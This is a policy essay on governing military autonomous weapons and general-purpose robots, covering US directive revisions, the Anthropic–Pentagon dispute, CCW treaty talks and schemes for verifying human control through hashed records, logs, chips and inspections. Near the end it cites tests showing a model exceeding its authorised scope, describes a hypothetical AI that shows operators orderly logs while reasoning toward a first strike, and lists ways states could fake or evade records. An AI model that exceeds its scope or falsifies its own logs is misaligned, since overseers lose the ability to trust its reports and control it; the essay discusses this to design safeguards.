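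The evidence is better on the staff who support responsible use of AI. GAO reported on 14 October 2026 that the Pentagon's responsible AI division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete in April. The council that coordinates this work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. This affects the weapons review directly, because the senior officials must check that a weapon's AI is consistent with the responsible AI plan.

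GAO also surveyed officials on ten of more than 300 AI projects, including tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Still, a general-purpose robot needs monitoring more than most systems do, because its uses are more likely to change.

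### The revision ordered in June

NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires a review of it every year. The update must take account of rapidly changing AI, respect the chain of command, and fit the memorandum's wider policy, which calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also for rigorous testing and AI that people can control. The memorandum doesn't specify whether the double approval should remain.

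The deadline was 3 September. In mid-August, *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives from the Department of War (also called the Department of Defense), still showed the text of 25 January 2023. No replacement appears to have come out by early December. The department could have revised the directive without publishing it, but the 2023 version was cleared for public release, and there is no public evidence that a new one is in force.

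Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and former Marine, objected within a week. In a letter of 12 June, he warned against a revision that speeds up fielding, compresses testing or limits commanders' ability to exercise judgement. His office listed six questions, including how the new text would prevent friendly fire and whether allies had been briefed on autonomous weapons in their territory. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. He had received no reply when he spoke to the news site NOTUS the following week.

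Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 text, was less worried. He told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that he trusted the military to prioritise reliability because forces want weapons that work. That is a good reason to expect a robot to hit what it aims at, but a weaker reason to expect limits on searching houses or taking trucks, since a robot could ignore those limits and still complete its mission.

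The directive does not require a human operator in the loop, and its review process lets senior officials approve weapons that select their own targets. A department official nevertheless told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

### The targeting doctrine and the new command

The Pentagon had already revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April, without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the document, and its report, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes a plan to move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also suggests that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them.

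The passages about AI are in a chapter on the future, so they don't authorise any particular weapon, and Directive 3000.09 still applies. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets" and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. That reply and the doctrine can both be true for now, but if the doctrine's forecast is right, the supervisor at the junction would go from approving each attack to watching for bad ones, which is a much weaker safeguard when the radio fails.

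On 29 June Hegseth also moved responsibility for buying such weapons to a single manager for uncrewed systems, including ground robots and autonomy software but excluding existing major programmes. Under the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), this manager sets safety certification standards, decides when a system is ready for mass production and can halt fielding. The under secretary for policy still leads on autonomy policy but must coordinate with the manager. Because the manager oversees the whole portfolio, they could quickly fix a fault shared by many robots. But the same memo tells everyone who supports the manager that "speed of execution is paramount", so the manager must decide whether to halt fielding while under pressure to deliver quickly.

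In September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. A memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for initial operations and 7 January as the deadline for sending Trump a proposed commander, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Vincent reports that such a command needs a statute. But lawyers at Greenberg Traurig, an American firm, think the president can create it under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, although the command may need Congress to grant the budget and buying powers Hegseth wants. If Congress does not do so, the secretary could delegate powers he already has, according to the November memo.

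### The defence bill

Congress could put limits on autonomous weapons into law, which a defence secretary can't rewrite in 90 days. This summer, a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in the annual defence bill (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The Senate text would bar the military from using AI to decide on a nuclear launch, and from using it to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon would also have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its safety testing, according to NOTUS.

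Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. The bill uses the directive's phrase about human judgement without defining it, so that clause might change little. Its reporting duty is more concrete and would give legislators a record of failures that they currently lack.

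The bill doesn't appear to have become law by early December. That month, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that the new command's place in the bill was in doubt. Democrats won both chambers in November and take over the committees on 3 January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If Congress doesn't finish the bill before then, it will have to start a new one.

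### Weapon reviews and "normal use"

States that have joined Additional Protocol I have a separate duty under its Article 36. When they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, they must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but carries out similar reviews under its own policy. Each state does its own review, usually in private, and only a minority are known to have a regular procedure.

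A reviewer usually works through questions like these:

1. Does a treaty ban the weapon outright, as with chemical weapons or blinding lasers?
2. Would it cause unnecessary suffering?
3. Can soldiers aim it at a specific military target and limit its effects?
4. For an autonomous weapon, can it be used in line with distinction, proportionality and precautions, given that software will select the targets?

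The ICRC's commentary on the protocol explains that reviewers judge the weapon by its normal or expected use. They don't have to foresee every misuse, since a soldier could misuse almost anything. This is sensible for a rifle, because its normal use is well known and the soldier holding it will make the remaining decisions.

A general-purpose robot has no obvious normal use. Its rifle and a machine gun could each pass a weapons review, and nobody would review a truck as a weapon. But these reviews wouldn't cover the robot's choice to put down the rifle and block an ambulance with the truck. Picking up an unfamiliar weapon from a ditch looks like normal use, because the robot's makers sell it on its ability to use whatever equipment is around, though a reviewer could call it misuse.

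The fourth question also has no single answer for such a robot. It might be lawful to let it select tanks as targets in an empty desert but unlawful to let it select people in a market. A review can handle this by approving stated uses and ruling out the rest, much as testers can certify a short list of configurations. Lawyers could write a meaningful assessment of each of the 12 configurations in the earlier testing example, but they couldn't do so for 2,400.

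Time pressure makes broad reviews less credible. In his September memo on counter-drone systems, Hegseth told lawyers to finish weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov. Ten days may well be enough for a device that only brings down drones, but it would be far too short for a robot with 12 configurations, unless most of them closely resembled something the lawyers had already reviewed.

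### Britain and China

Britain's main rules are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It applies to AI throughout the ministry, whether or not it is part of a weapon. Each defence organisation must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. More senior people decide on more serious risks.

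A humanoid bought to load trucks would fall under JSP 936 from the first day because it uses AI, whereas the American Directive 3000.09 would not apply until somebody armed it. But rules that cover everything from payroll software to missiles have to be general, so a British project team has more to interpret. JSP 936 relies on officers across the ministry, while the American directive sets a fixed approval step for autonomous weapons. Britain also has to carry out Article 36 reviews, and its 2022 policy opposes weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement".

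China has published a definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons, but no comparable approval procedure. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks, it listed five features of such weapons: they are lethal, no human controls them at any point in the task, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill regardless of conditions or targets, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. It described weapons as acceptable if they stay under human control, people can suspend them at any time, and they can comply with the law of war.

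If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, the definition excludes almost nothing that an army would want. The robot at the junction has a stop command, so it would fall outside the definition even if it selected people by itself and learned new tasks overnight. The fifth feature would be more useful as a separate ground for refusing a weapon, because it describes a real risk of general-purpose machines that American and British policy mostly treats as a matter for testing.

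### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can add their own restrictions to the government's rules. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon but excluded their use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and in February he demanded that Anthropic drop the two exclusions.

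Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in a statement on 26 February. He wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but objected that today's most advanced models aren't reliable enough to run them. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability and that the Pentagon hadn't accepted.

The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage American systems. Anthropic sued in two courts in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law. By late October the company was asking that court's full bench to rehear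 its case, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*.

The exceptions had still permitted a lot of military use. NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. A limit on fully autonomous weapons doesn't stop a model from recommending targets that a person then approves, perhaps in a few seconds.

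NSPM-11 made the Pentagon's position general policy. The White House told agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of military AI, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year.

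That plainly rules out a remote off switch controlled by the supplier. It is less clear whether it also rules out refusals that developers have trained into a model. If a robot refuses to shoot prisoners, officials might disagree about whether that is a safety feature or a company preventing use. The government could settle the question by testing the refusals and approving them before delivery.

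### OpenAI's terms and the robot makers' pledge

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's collapsed. The contract language OpenAI published at the end of February allows its models to be used for all lawful purposes, but bars them from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. It also cites the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 on testing.

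A ban that applies only where policy requires human control looks similar to Anthropic's exception but is probably much weaker. The directive requires appropriate human judgement but not a human decision on each target, and it lets officials approve weapons that select their own targets. The ban may therefore not cover an approved autonomous weapon, and the department can change its own policy.

OpenAI also said it would provide the models only through the cloud, not for installation on the machines themselves, and this limit may matter more for a robot. A robot that loses its radio link can't use a model in a data centre, so the limit would keep OpenAI's models from running the junction robot when it is hardest to supervise. A cloud model could still plan the robot's actions while the link worked.

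In October 2022 six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics and the Chinese firm Unitree, pledged not to weaponize their general-purpose robots or the software that runs them, and not to help others do so. They promised to review customers' intended uses "when possible". They said they did not object to existing technologies that states use to defend themselves.

The pledge binds only the companies that signed it, and no outside body checks compliance. Foundation, which didn't exist when the pledge was signed, openly sells to armies. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed a robot dog firing a rifle during an exercise with Cambodia. It looked like a Unitree machine, though Unitree denied selling to the Chinese military. The denial could be true even if the robot was Unitree's, because anyone can buy one through a reseller and bolt a gun to it. A manufacturer could make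 this harder by having the robot shut down when it detects an unapproved attachment, but an army with good engineers could probably bypass that.

### Who should set the limits

The best argument for suppliers' limits is that suppliers know things the buyer doesn't. OpenAI's own tests, for example, showed GPT-6.1 Astra exceeding its authorised scope. A company with such results has good reason to refuse to let the model choose targets, just as an aircraft maker can refuse to certify an aeroplane for a manoeuvre that might break its wings. Suppliers can also act before Congress does, and the American government is revising its own limits. If officials can remove every restriction from a weapon that obeys them, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few outside checks left, including against a coup by people who control the robots.

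The argument for leaving limits to governments starts with accountability, since voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. A company also doesn't know what a unit is facing, and might block a lawful defence that it didn't foresee when it wrote its terms. If the humanoid, the truck and the drones come from three suppliers, the unit could find out in the middle of an attack that one supplier's terms stop its machines from taking part. Suppliers can also change their minds. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, so an army or a public that relied on such promises would be depending on company strategy.

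Much of this disagreement is about when the limit takes effect. If both sides agree on a restriction before delivery, the army has time to plan around it or buy from someone else. It has no such time if the company can disable a robot during a battle, so NSPM-11 is right to forbid a switch that allows this. Suppliers should therefore be free to state which uses they have tested and to decline the rest, while governments decide when force is lawful and justified.

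The government should be equally free to buy from another company. Branding a company a security risk for declining a use goes further, because it threatens the company's other business and discourages other suppliers from reporting that their models aren't ready. It also gives the Pentagon little extra freedom, since other companies will sell to it on looser terms and it can adapt a model whose weights anyone can download, in which case no supplier can refuse.

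## International rules and ways to verify compliance

A national rule binds only the state that makes it. An army whose robots need a supervisor's approval for every shot may lose to an enemy whose robots need none, so it has reason to want common rules and a way to check that others follow them. Since 2014, states have discussed such rules in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers.

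### Banning some weapons and limiting the rest

Most states that want new rules favour a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and limit the rest. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by the CCW's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, takes this approach. It would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use in line with international humanitarian law, and any use of a weapon whose effects the user can't anticipate and limit as that law requires. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself, and that no weapon be able to change its mission significantly without a person's involvement.

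The ban on weapons that can't comply with the law adds little, because using them is already illegal. The ban on unpredictable effects could matter much more for a general-purpose robot. If a commander doesn't know whether the robot will use the rifle, the truck or a mortar, nobody can credibly claim to have anticipated its effects. An army might therefore have to restrict the robot to a few tested configurations before using it.

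The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants broader bans. In August, ICRC (2026) repeated its call to ban autonomous weapons from targeting people and to limit their targets to objects that are military by nature. It also wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users probably won't know who or what such weapons will strike, or when or where.

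Since 2021, the Red Cross has recommended that weapons that stay legal be limited in their targets, area, duration and scale of use, that they be kept away from civilians, and that a person be able to step in. It gives no figures because the right ones depend on the weapon and the place. The table applies these limits to the junction, with hypothetical figures.

| Limit | At the junction | What happens when the robot changes weapon or task |
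|---|---|---|
| Targets | Tanks and other objects that are military by nature | The rifle can do little to a tank, but a rocket launcher could destroy one |
| Area | A geofence two kilometres square | A longer-range weapon can hit things far outside the fence |
| Duration | 12 hours | A permission that was reasonable for a robot on foot may be far too long for one with a truck |
| Scale | Five attacks | Five rifle shots and five mortar shells count the same |
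| Presence of civilians | None on the road | A search takes the robot into houses, where nobody knows who is inside |

The effect on area can be large. If the robot can walk anywhere inside the fence and its weapon has a range of $r$ kilometres, the area its fire could reach, in square kilometres, is

$$4 + 8r + \pi r^2.$$

The terms stand for the square, a strip along each side, and a quarter-circle at each corner. The area is about 33 square kilometres with a rifle whose bullets are still dangerous at two kilometres, and about 214 with a heavy mortar that reaches seven kilometres, even though the robot stays inside its fence in both cases.

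Limits written for single-purpose weapons need an extra condition for a general-purpose robot. The robot's permission should name its weapon, vehicle and task, and if any of these changes, the permission should lapse until a person renews it. The draft's recommendation about changes to the mission is similar, but a state could argue that swapping a rifle for a machine gun isn't a "significant" change.

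### Whether the robot counts

The expert group finished its work on 4 September with a report that all its members accepted. That afternoon its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said that whether a system fits the group's description of an autonomous weapon depends on what it can do, not on its primary function or intended purpose, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. The group had considered proposals based on purpose but had not adopted them.

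This helps to regulate general-purpose robots, because an army couldn't exempt an armed humanoid by calling it a porter. The American exemptions, by contrast, depend largely on intended use.

The word "capable" is ambiguous when a robot can learn new tasks from software. If it covers anything the robot could do after an update, it might include every humanoid warehouse robot with hands and a camera. But if only the software installed today counts, a state could store the autonomous mode separately and install it when war breaks out. A sensible middle course would be to count any software that a state has developed or tested for the robot, whether or not it is installed.

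The December draft also described the weapon as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". A turret with a built-in gun clearly fits. It is less clear whether a robot that picks up a rifle it finds would fit, since nobody integrated the two beforehand. A truck that the robot drives into a crowd might not count as a weapon.

In den Bosch, much like the American definition, counts a robot as autonomous if it chooses from a class of targets rather than attacking a group that people have identified. A robot ordered to shoot "enemy fighters who approach the junction" would therefore be autonomous, because the order only describes a class of targets.

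### What the experts cut

The September report was weaker than earlier drafts. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) credits it with affirming that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. But some states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on cuts. The final version dropped references to the design and development of weapons, to ethics, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also narrowed the scope from all international law to international humanitarian law.

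Two of these cuts matter particularly for general-purpose robots. Engineers decide how broad a robot's abilities will be when they design it, so rules that apply only to use take effect after the hard-to-control machine has been built. International humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, so an instrument limited to that law's scope might not cover a robot that a government sends to surround its own parliament.

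### The November conference

The CCW's parties met for their Seventh Review Conference from 16 to 20 November. Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed starting negotiations on a treaty. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the group wanted 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable: 15 days of talks in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028.

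The conference kept the 2028 date but dropped the commitment to negotiate. According to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by then. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The experts can still recommend a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

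Campaigners called this a watered-down mandate, while Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement. The change of verb may matter less than either side suggests, because the CCW works by consensus and one state could still have blocked a protocol at the end of formal negotiations. The bigger loss is probably time, since states may now spend two years without agreeing whether they are writing a treaty, and Scout AI's Fury could be ready for deployment before they finish.

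Support for binding rules was nevertheless growing. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in favour of a binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). On 29 October, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution that the Red Cross, quoted in the A News report, described as a call to negotiate an instrument. Those states may not all want a binding one.

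### Who opposed binding rules, and why

Russia led the opposition. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing the Guardian, reports that Russia used delaying tactics from the first day and that diplomats accused it of acting in bad faith. At a preparatory meeting in September, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate had argued that existing law already applies fully to weapons with AI, and said he saw no convincing case for new restrictions. He added that such weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control.

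Hardly anyone at the Geneva talks disputes that existing law applies to autonomous weapons. But the law doesn't specify how large an area such a weapon may cover or how long it may run, so armies could set very different limits while all claiming to obey it. If each state also chooses its own form of human control, states have no common standard for checking one another's compliance.

The United States also would not accept a binding treaty, although diplomats told the Guardian that its delegates had looked for a compromise. The US has long preferred voluntary commitments, such as the political declaration on military AI it launched in 2023. Activists quoted by the Associated Press accuse both countries of wanting fewer limits on developing these weapons.

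Türkiye, which exports armed drones, gave more detailed objections in September. Its delegate said that the group's work should not become a step towards binding rules, and that references to human control should not require constant direct control of a weapon. She also said that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. That condition would rule out some of the most direct ways to check what a robot's software does.

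Reports conflict about other countries. Antena 3 lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the opponents of a binding law, but the same article says that European and NATO states, as well as China and Iran, supported a new protocol or were open to one. Ukraine relies on autonomy to get past Russian jamming, but the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua lists it among the states that supported or would accept a protocol.

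Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as states did with cluster munitions in 2008. That would avoid the veto and might produce all the bans the Red Cross has proposed. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the cluster munitions treaty, and the countries most likely to build autonomous weapons might not join a similar treaty on them.

### Why software is hard to inspect

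Under any agreement, states would have to work out how to tell whether others were complying. The CCW has no inspectors. In November, procedural disputes even stopped its parties from reviewing how well they were carrying out its existing rules, according to Nakamitsu.

Older arms-control treaties mostly limited things that inspectors could count or measure. A 1987 treaty, for example, banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that the two missiles looked the same from outside but carried different arrangements of warheads, so inspectors measured the neutrons coming from them. A state can't change those neutron emissions by editing a file, as it could a limit written into a robot's software.

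Two otherwise identical robots might differ in one setting, which makes one fire only after it receives a message from its supervisor and the other fire when its own software finds a target. An inspector could examine the first robot on Monday and find everything in order, but if someone then changed that setting, the robot could be choosing its own targets by Tuesday.

Watching a robot from a distance can't reliably show whether a person approved its attack. If it fires a tenth of a second after someone appears, no person could have approved the shot, but its designers can add a delay to hide this. If it keeps attacking while a jammer blocks its radio, it may be choosing targets itself or finishing an attack that a person approved earlier.

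Investigators have already faced this problem. In 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya the year before, and that the drones could attack without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer replied that an operator has to order each attack. The panel had photographs of wreckage, but these don't show which mode a drone was in.

### Five ways to check

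Most proposals for checking compliance fall under one of the headings in this table. They can be combined, but the first two help only if someone later examines the records.

| Proposal | What it records or examines | Who checks | Secrets it exposes | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed records | What the operator saw and decided before each attack | A treaty body, after a complaint | Sensor quality and tactics, but only in the records it opens | Stage a human approval, then seal it |
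| Cryptographic logs | The robot's software version, mode, commands and actions | Investigators, after an incident | Movements, target profiles and software faults | Feed the logger false data |
| Inspections | The robot's wiring, parts or code | Foreign or international inspectors | The design and its weaknesses | Pass the inspection, then change the robot |
| Declarations | Numbers, models, weapons and autonomous modes | Other states, using their own intelligence | The size and make-up of the force | Leave some robots out |
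| Incident investigation | Wreckage, video, radio recordings and witnesses | An international team | Where units were and what they were doing | Block access or destroy evidence |

### Sealed records of human control

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), proposed a way round the difficulty of finding forbidden software. Instead of asking inspectors to prove that a weapon has no autonomous mode, they would have states keep evidence that a person controlled each attack. A scheme of this kind could work as follows:

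1. The supervisor's console saves the images on the screen, the supervisor's identity and decision, and the time of each step.
2. Software turns the whole record into a short code called a hash, which acts as a seal. Changing a single pixel would produce a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the record.
3. The state sends the hash to a treaty body straight away and keeps the record itself.
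4. If someone later alleges that the robot acted alone, the treaty body asks for the record of that attack.
5. It calculates the hash again. If the two match, nobody has altered the record since the state sealed it.

The seal can be written as

$$s = H(\text{record}, r),$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $r$ is a long random number that the state reveals only with the record. Without $r$, a rival could guess at the contents of a simple record, such as "target approved at 02:14", and test each guess against the seal.

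This protects secrets well, because the treaty body normally sees only meaningless codes. It could also expose careless supervision. If the time stamps showed that a supervisor had approved 60 targets in two minutes, few people would accept that as human control, even though a human had technically made each decision.

A hash of the robot's record, sent to the treaty body, shows only that the record hasn't changed since it was sealed. Because the state writes the record, it could let the robot fire, have an officer press "approve" a moment later, and adjust the clock before sealing. Requiring the hash before the shot would make this harder, but the robot then couldn't fire without a link to the treaty body, and few armies would accept that in a firefight. A state could also leave out an attack completely, and then only outside evidence, such as a witness's video, would reveal the omission.

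The scheme fits a complete ban on autonomous attacks better than it fits the two-part proposal. If a treaty allows a weapon to select tanks by itself in an empty desert, no human decides on each tank, so the state has no such decision to record. It would have to seal the commander's order instead, including the area, the time limit, the permitted targets and what the commander knew about civilians nearby. Inspectors could then compare the order with where the weapon went.

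### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

A sealed record covers only a person's decision, so a separate log could record the robot's software version, its current mode, every command, every weapon it picked up and every action its filter blocked. Such a log is particularly useful for a general-purpose robot, because many of its harmful acts, such as blocking the road to a hospital when it parks, never pass through a targeting screen.

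Engineers can link the entries so that a later change is obvious. The hash of each entry depends on the one before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i),$$

where $e_i$ is entry number $i$. If an officer rewrites entry 500 in a log of 10,000, every hash from 500 onwards changes. The army needs to give the treaty body only the last hash of the day to prevent anyone from rewriting the day's events later without detection.

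After an incident, investigators would compare the log with physical evidence and look for discrepancies, such as three logged shots but nine cartridge cases on the ground. They might be able to examine only the relevant ten minutes, since the hashes can confirm that those entries belong to the full log without revealing the rest.

The log is only as reliable as the equipment that writes it. A state that controls the logging chip could feed it false commands or hold the key that signs the entries. The log could also burn with the robot, and an army might sometimes welcome its loss.

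A capable AI model could produce a misleading log without any order from its owners. Fujimoto and Benz describe a hypothetical nuclear command system that shows its operators orderly records of authentication and confirmation while its actual reasoning moves towards a first strike. A robot's log should therefore come from separate hardware that reads the motors, the trigger and the radio directly, not from the model's own account of its actions. The expert group cut "traceability" from its report, which will probably make it harder to get such a requirement adopted.

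### Inspecting the code and the machine

Inspectors could read a robot's code to check whether it can choose its own targets, but this would expose a lot, including the target profile, which an enemy could use to design decoys. Türkiye has already refused to share source code. Inspectors would also learn little about a neural network from reading the code, and Fujimoto and Benz say that methods for interpreting such networks aren't yet mature enough to provide evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

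A less intrusive method checks only whether the approved software is still running. It borrows from techniques that computer makers use to detect tampering:

1. Inspectors and the state agree on a software version, perhaps after testing it together at a secure site, and record its hash.
2. A security chip inside each robot calculates the hash of the software whenever the robot starts.
3. On a later visit, the inspectors send the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted.
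4. The chip signs the number together with the current hash.
5. If the signature is genuine and the hashes match, the robot started with the approved version.

This would catch an ordinary overnight update, but not a second computer hidden behind the battery, or an autonomous mode already in the approved version that a secret signal switches on. Both sides would also have to trust the chip, which one of them or an ally probably made. And if the developers update the robot every month, the inspectors would have to approve 12 versions a year or leave the army with outdated software.

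Physical inspection is cruder but harder to defeat. An inspector can check whether the rifle's firing circuit needs a signal from outside the robot, whether the gun is bolted to its mount, and whether the robot's hands could fit inside a trigger guard. The inspected state can cover sensors and armour during the visit, much as states may shroud sensitive equipment during chemical weapons inspections. To cheat, the state would have to rebuild the robots after the inspectors left, which takes workers, parts and time.

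Inspectors could examine a random sample of robots instead of every one. Suppose a state has 1,000 robots and has illegally altered 50 of them. If inspectors choose 60 at random, they have about a 96% chance of picking at least one altered robot. If the state has altered only five, the chance falls to about 27%. These figures assume that the inspectors would recognise the alteration and that the state can't reverse it before letting them in. The state could change a setting back in a few seconds, but it would struggle to hide new hands within an hour.

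### Declarations and investigations

Declarations are the least demanding measure. A state could publish how many armed robots it has, what weapons and vehicles they may use, whether they have an autonomous mode, and how it reviewed them. Other states would compare this with satellite pictures, export records, captured machines and reports from their spies. If a state declared 500 cargo humanoids but its army had also ordered 500 rifle mounts to fit them, other states would have reason to doubt the declaration.

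States can easily make false declarations, and general-purpose robots make this easier because the same machine may carry supplies or stand guard. Declarations can still be useful because they create a public statement that a later incident can show to be false, and they may prevent a misunderstanding between states that would both prefer to keep humans in control.

When something has gone wrong, investigators would secure the site, collect the wreckage, interview witnesses, ask for the sealed record and the log, and compare all the evidence. They can do some of this without the suspect's help. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, a Dutch-led team used fragments, intercepted calls and photographs to trace the launcher to a Russian brigade, despite Russia's denials.

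Those methods identified a weapon and the unit it came from, but they would be much worse at showing that a robot, rather than a person at a console, had chosen the target. Without the log, a state could say, perhaps truthfully, that a tired operator had made a mistake. The December draft required states to investigate possible violations only through their own internal mechanisms and gave no one else the right to take part.

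A treaty could deal with missing or invalid records by shifting the burden of proof. If a state couldn't produce a valid record of a disputed attack, the treaty body would treat the attack as a violation. States would then have a strong reason to keep good records. But some records would be lost through no fault of the state when a robot was destroyed, and an enemy could exploit the rule by destroying records deliberately.

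### The sceptics' case and the reply

Sceptics conclude that states can't verify limits on autonomy and shouldn't pretend to. Even perfect peacetime inspections would show only how the robots behave in peacetime. A state could obey the treaty for ten years, then install the autonomous mode at the start of a war, when its radios stopped working and it had the most to gain. A government that had trusted the treaty might then have no comparable weapon.

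The best precedent Fujimoto and Benz offer is the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years. They say countries have since failed to agree on verification because so many governments and companies are involved, research skills have spread worldwide, and most of the technology has peaceful uses. All three reasons apply to robots too, and Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be even harder to verify, because software is intangible and changes quickly. They also report the objection that verification can be dangerous, because a state that opens its weapons to inspection may reveal weaknesses to an enemy.

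Supporters of limits can reply that a treaty doesn't have to catch every violation to be worth having. Five altered robots out of 1,000 probably won't decide a war, whereas 500 might, and inspectors are far more likely to find one of the 500. Secret preparations on that scale also involve many people, any of whom could talk. A state that switches on an untested mode in the first hours of a war puts its own troops at serious risk, but testing the mode beforehand may reveal the violation.

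Some weapons rules have lasted without verification. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers, adopted in 1995, has no inspectors, and no army is known to have used such weapons widely since. It's hard to say how much of this is due to the ban, because armies never seem to have wanted blinding lasers very badly. They do want autonomy, so an unverified ban on autonomous weapons may be harder to sustain.

A stronger reply is to limit robots' physical features instead of their software. In SALT II, a 1979 arms-control treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to distinguish some bombers by visible differences related to their function, so that satellites could help count those able to carry cruise missiles. The treaty never came into force, but the idea was sound. States could similarly agree that robots that can grip a rifle may not have an autonomous targeting mode, or that autonomous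 guns must sit on fixed mounts and have small magazines.

This would work fairly well for a humanoid, whose danger comes partly from its hands, but badly for a control program like Fury, which runs on ordinary drones and vehicles that look the same with or without it. For such programs, states would have to rely on logs, records and investigations, and accept that a determined cheat could probably evade them. Verification is therefore weakest for the kind of general-purpose system likely to enter service first.

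Weak verification can still support a modest rule. A state is more likely to keep a limit that barely weakens it, such as barring robots from firing at people in a crowded area when the communications link drops, than one that would make it lose a battle. Fujimoto and Benz add that rivals may each benefit from insisting that the other side keep humans in charge, because an enemy's fully autonomous force could be even more dangerous than one commanded by officers they don't trust.

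### A call to AI researchers

At a major machine-learning conference in 2026, Fujimoto and Benz of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory argued that diplomats can't design verification for software without technical help, and that AI researchers should take a leading part. They called for precise definitions of dangerous military capabilities, tamper-resistant safeguards, and agreements on which weights, code, training data and logs an inspector may see while the rest stays hidden.

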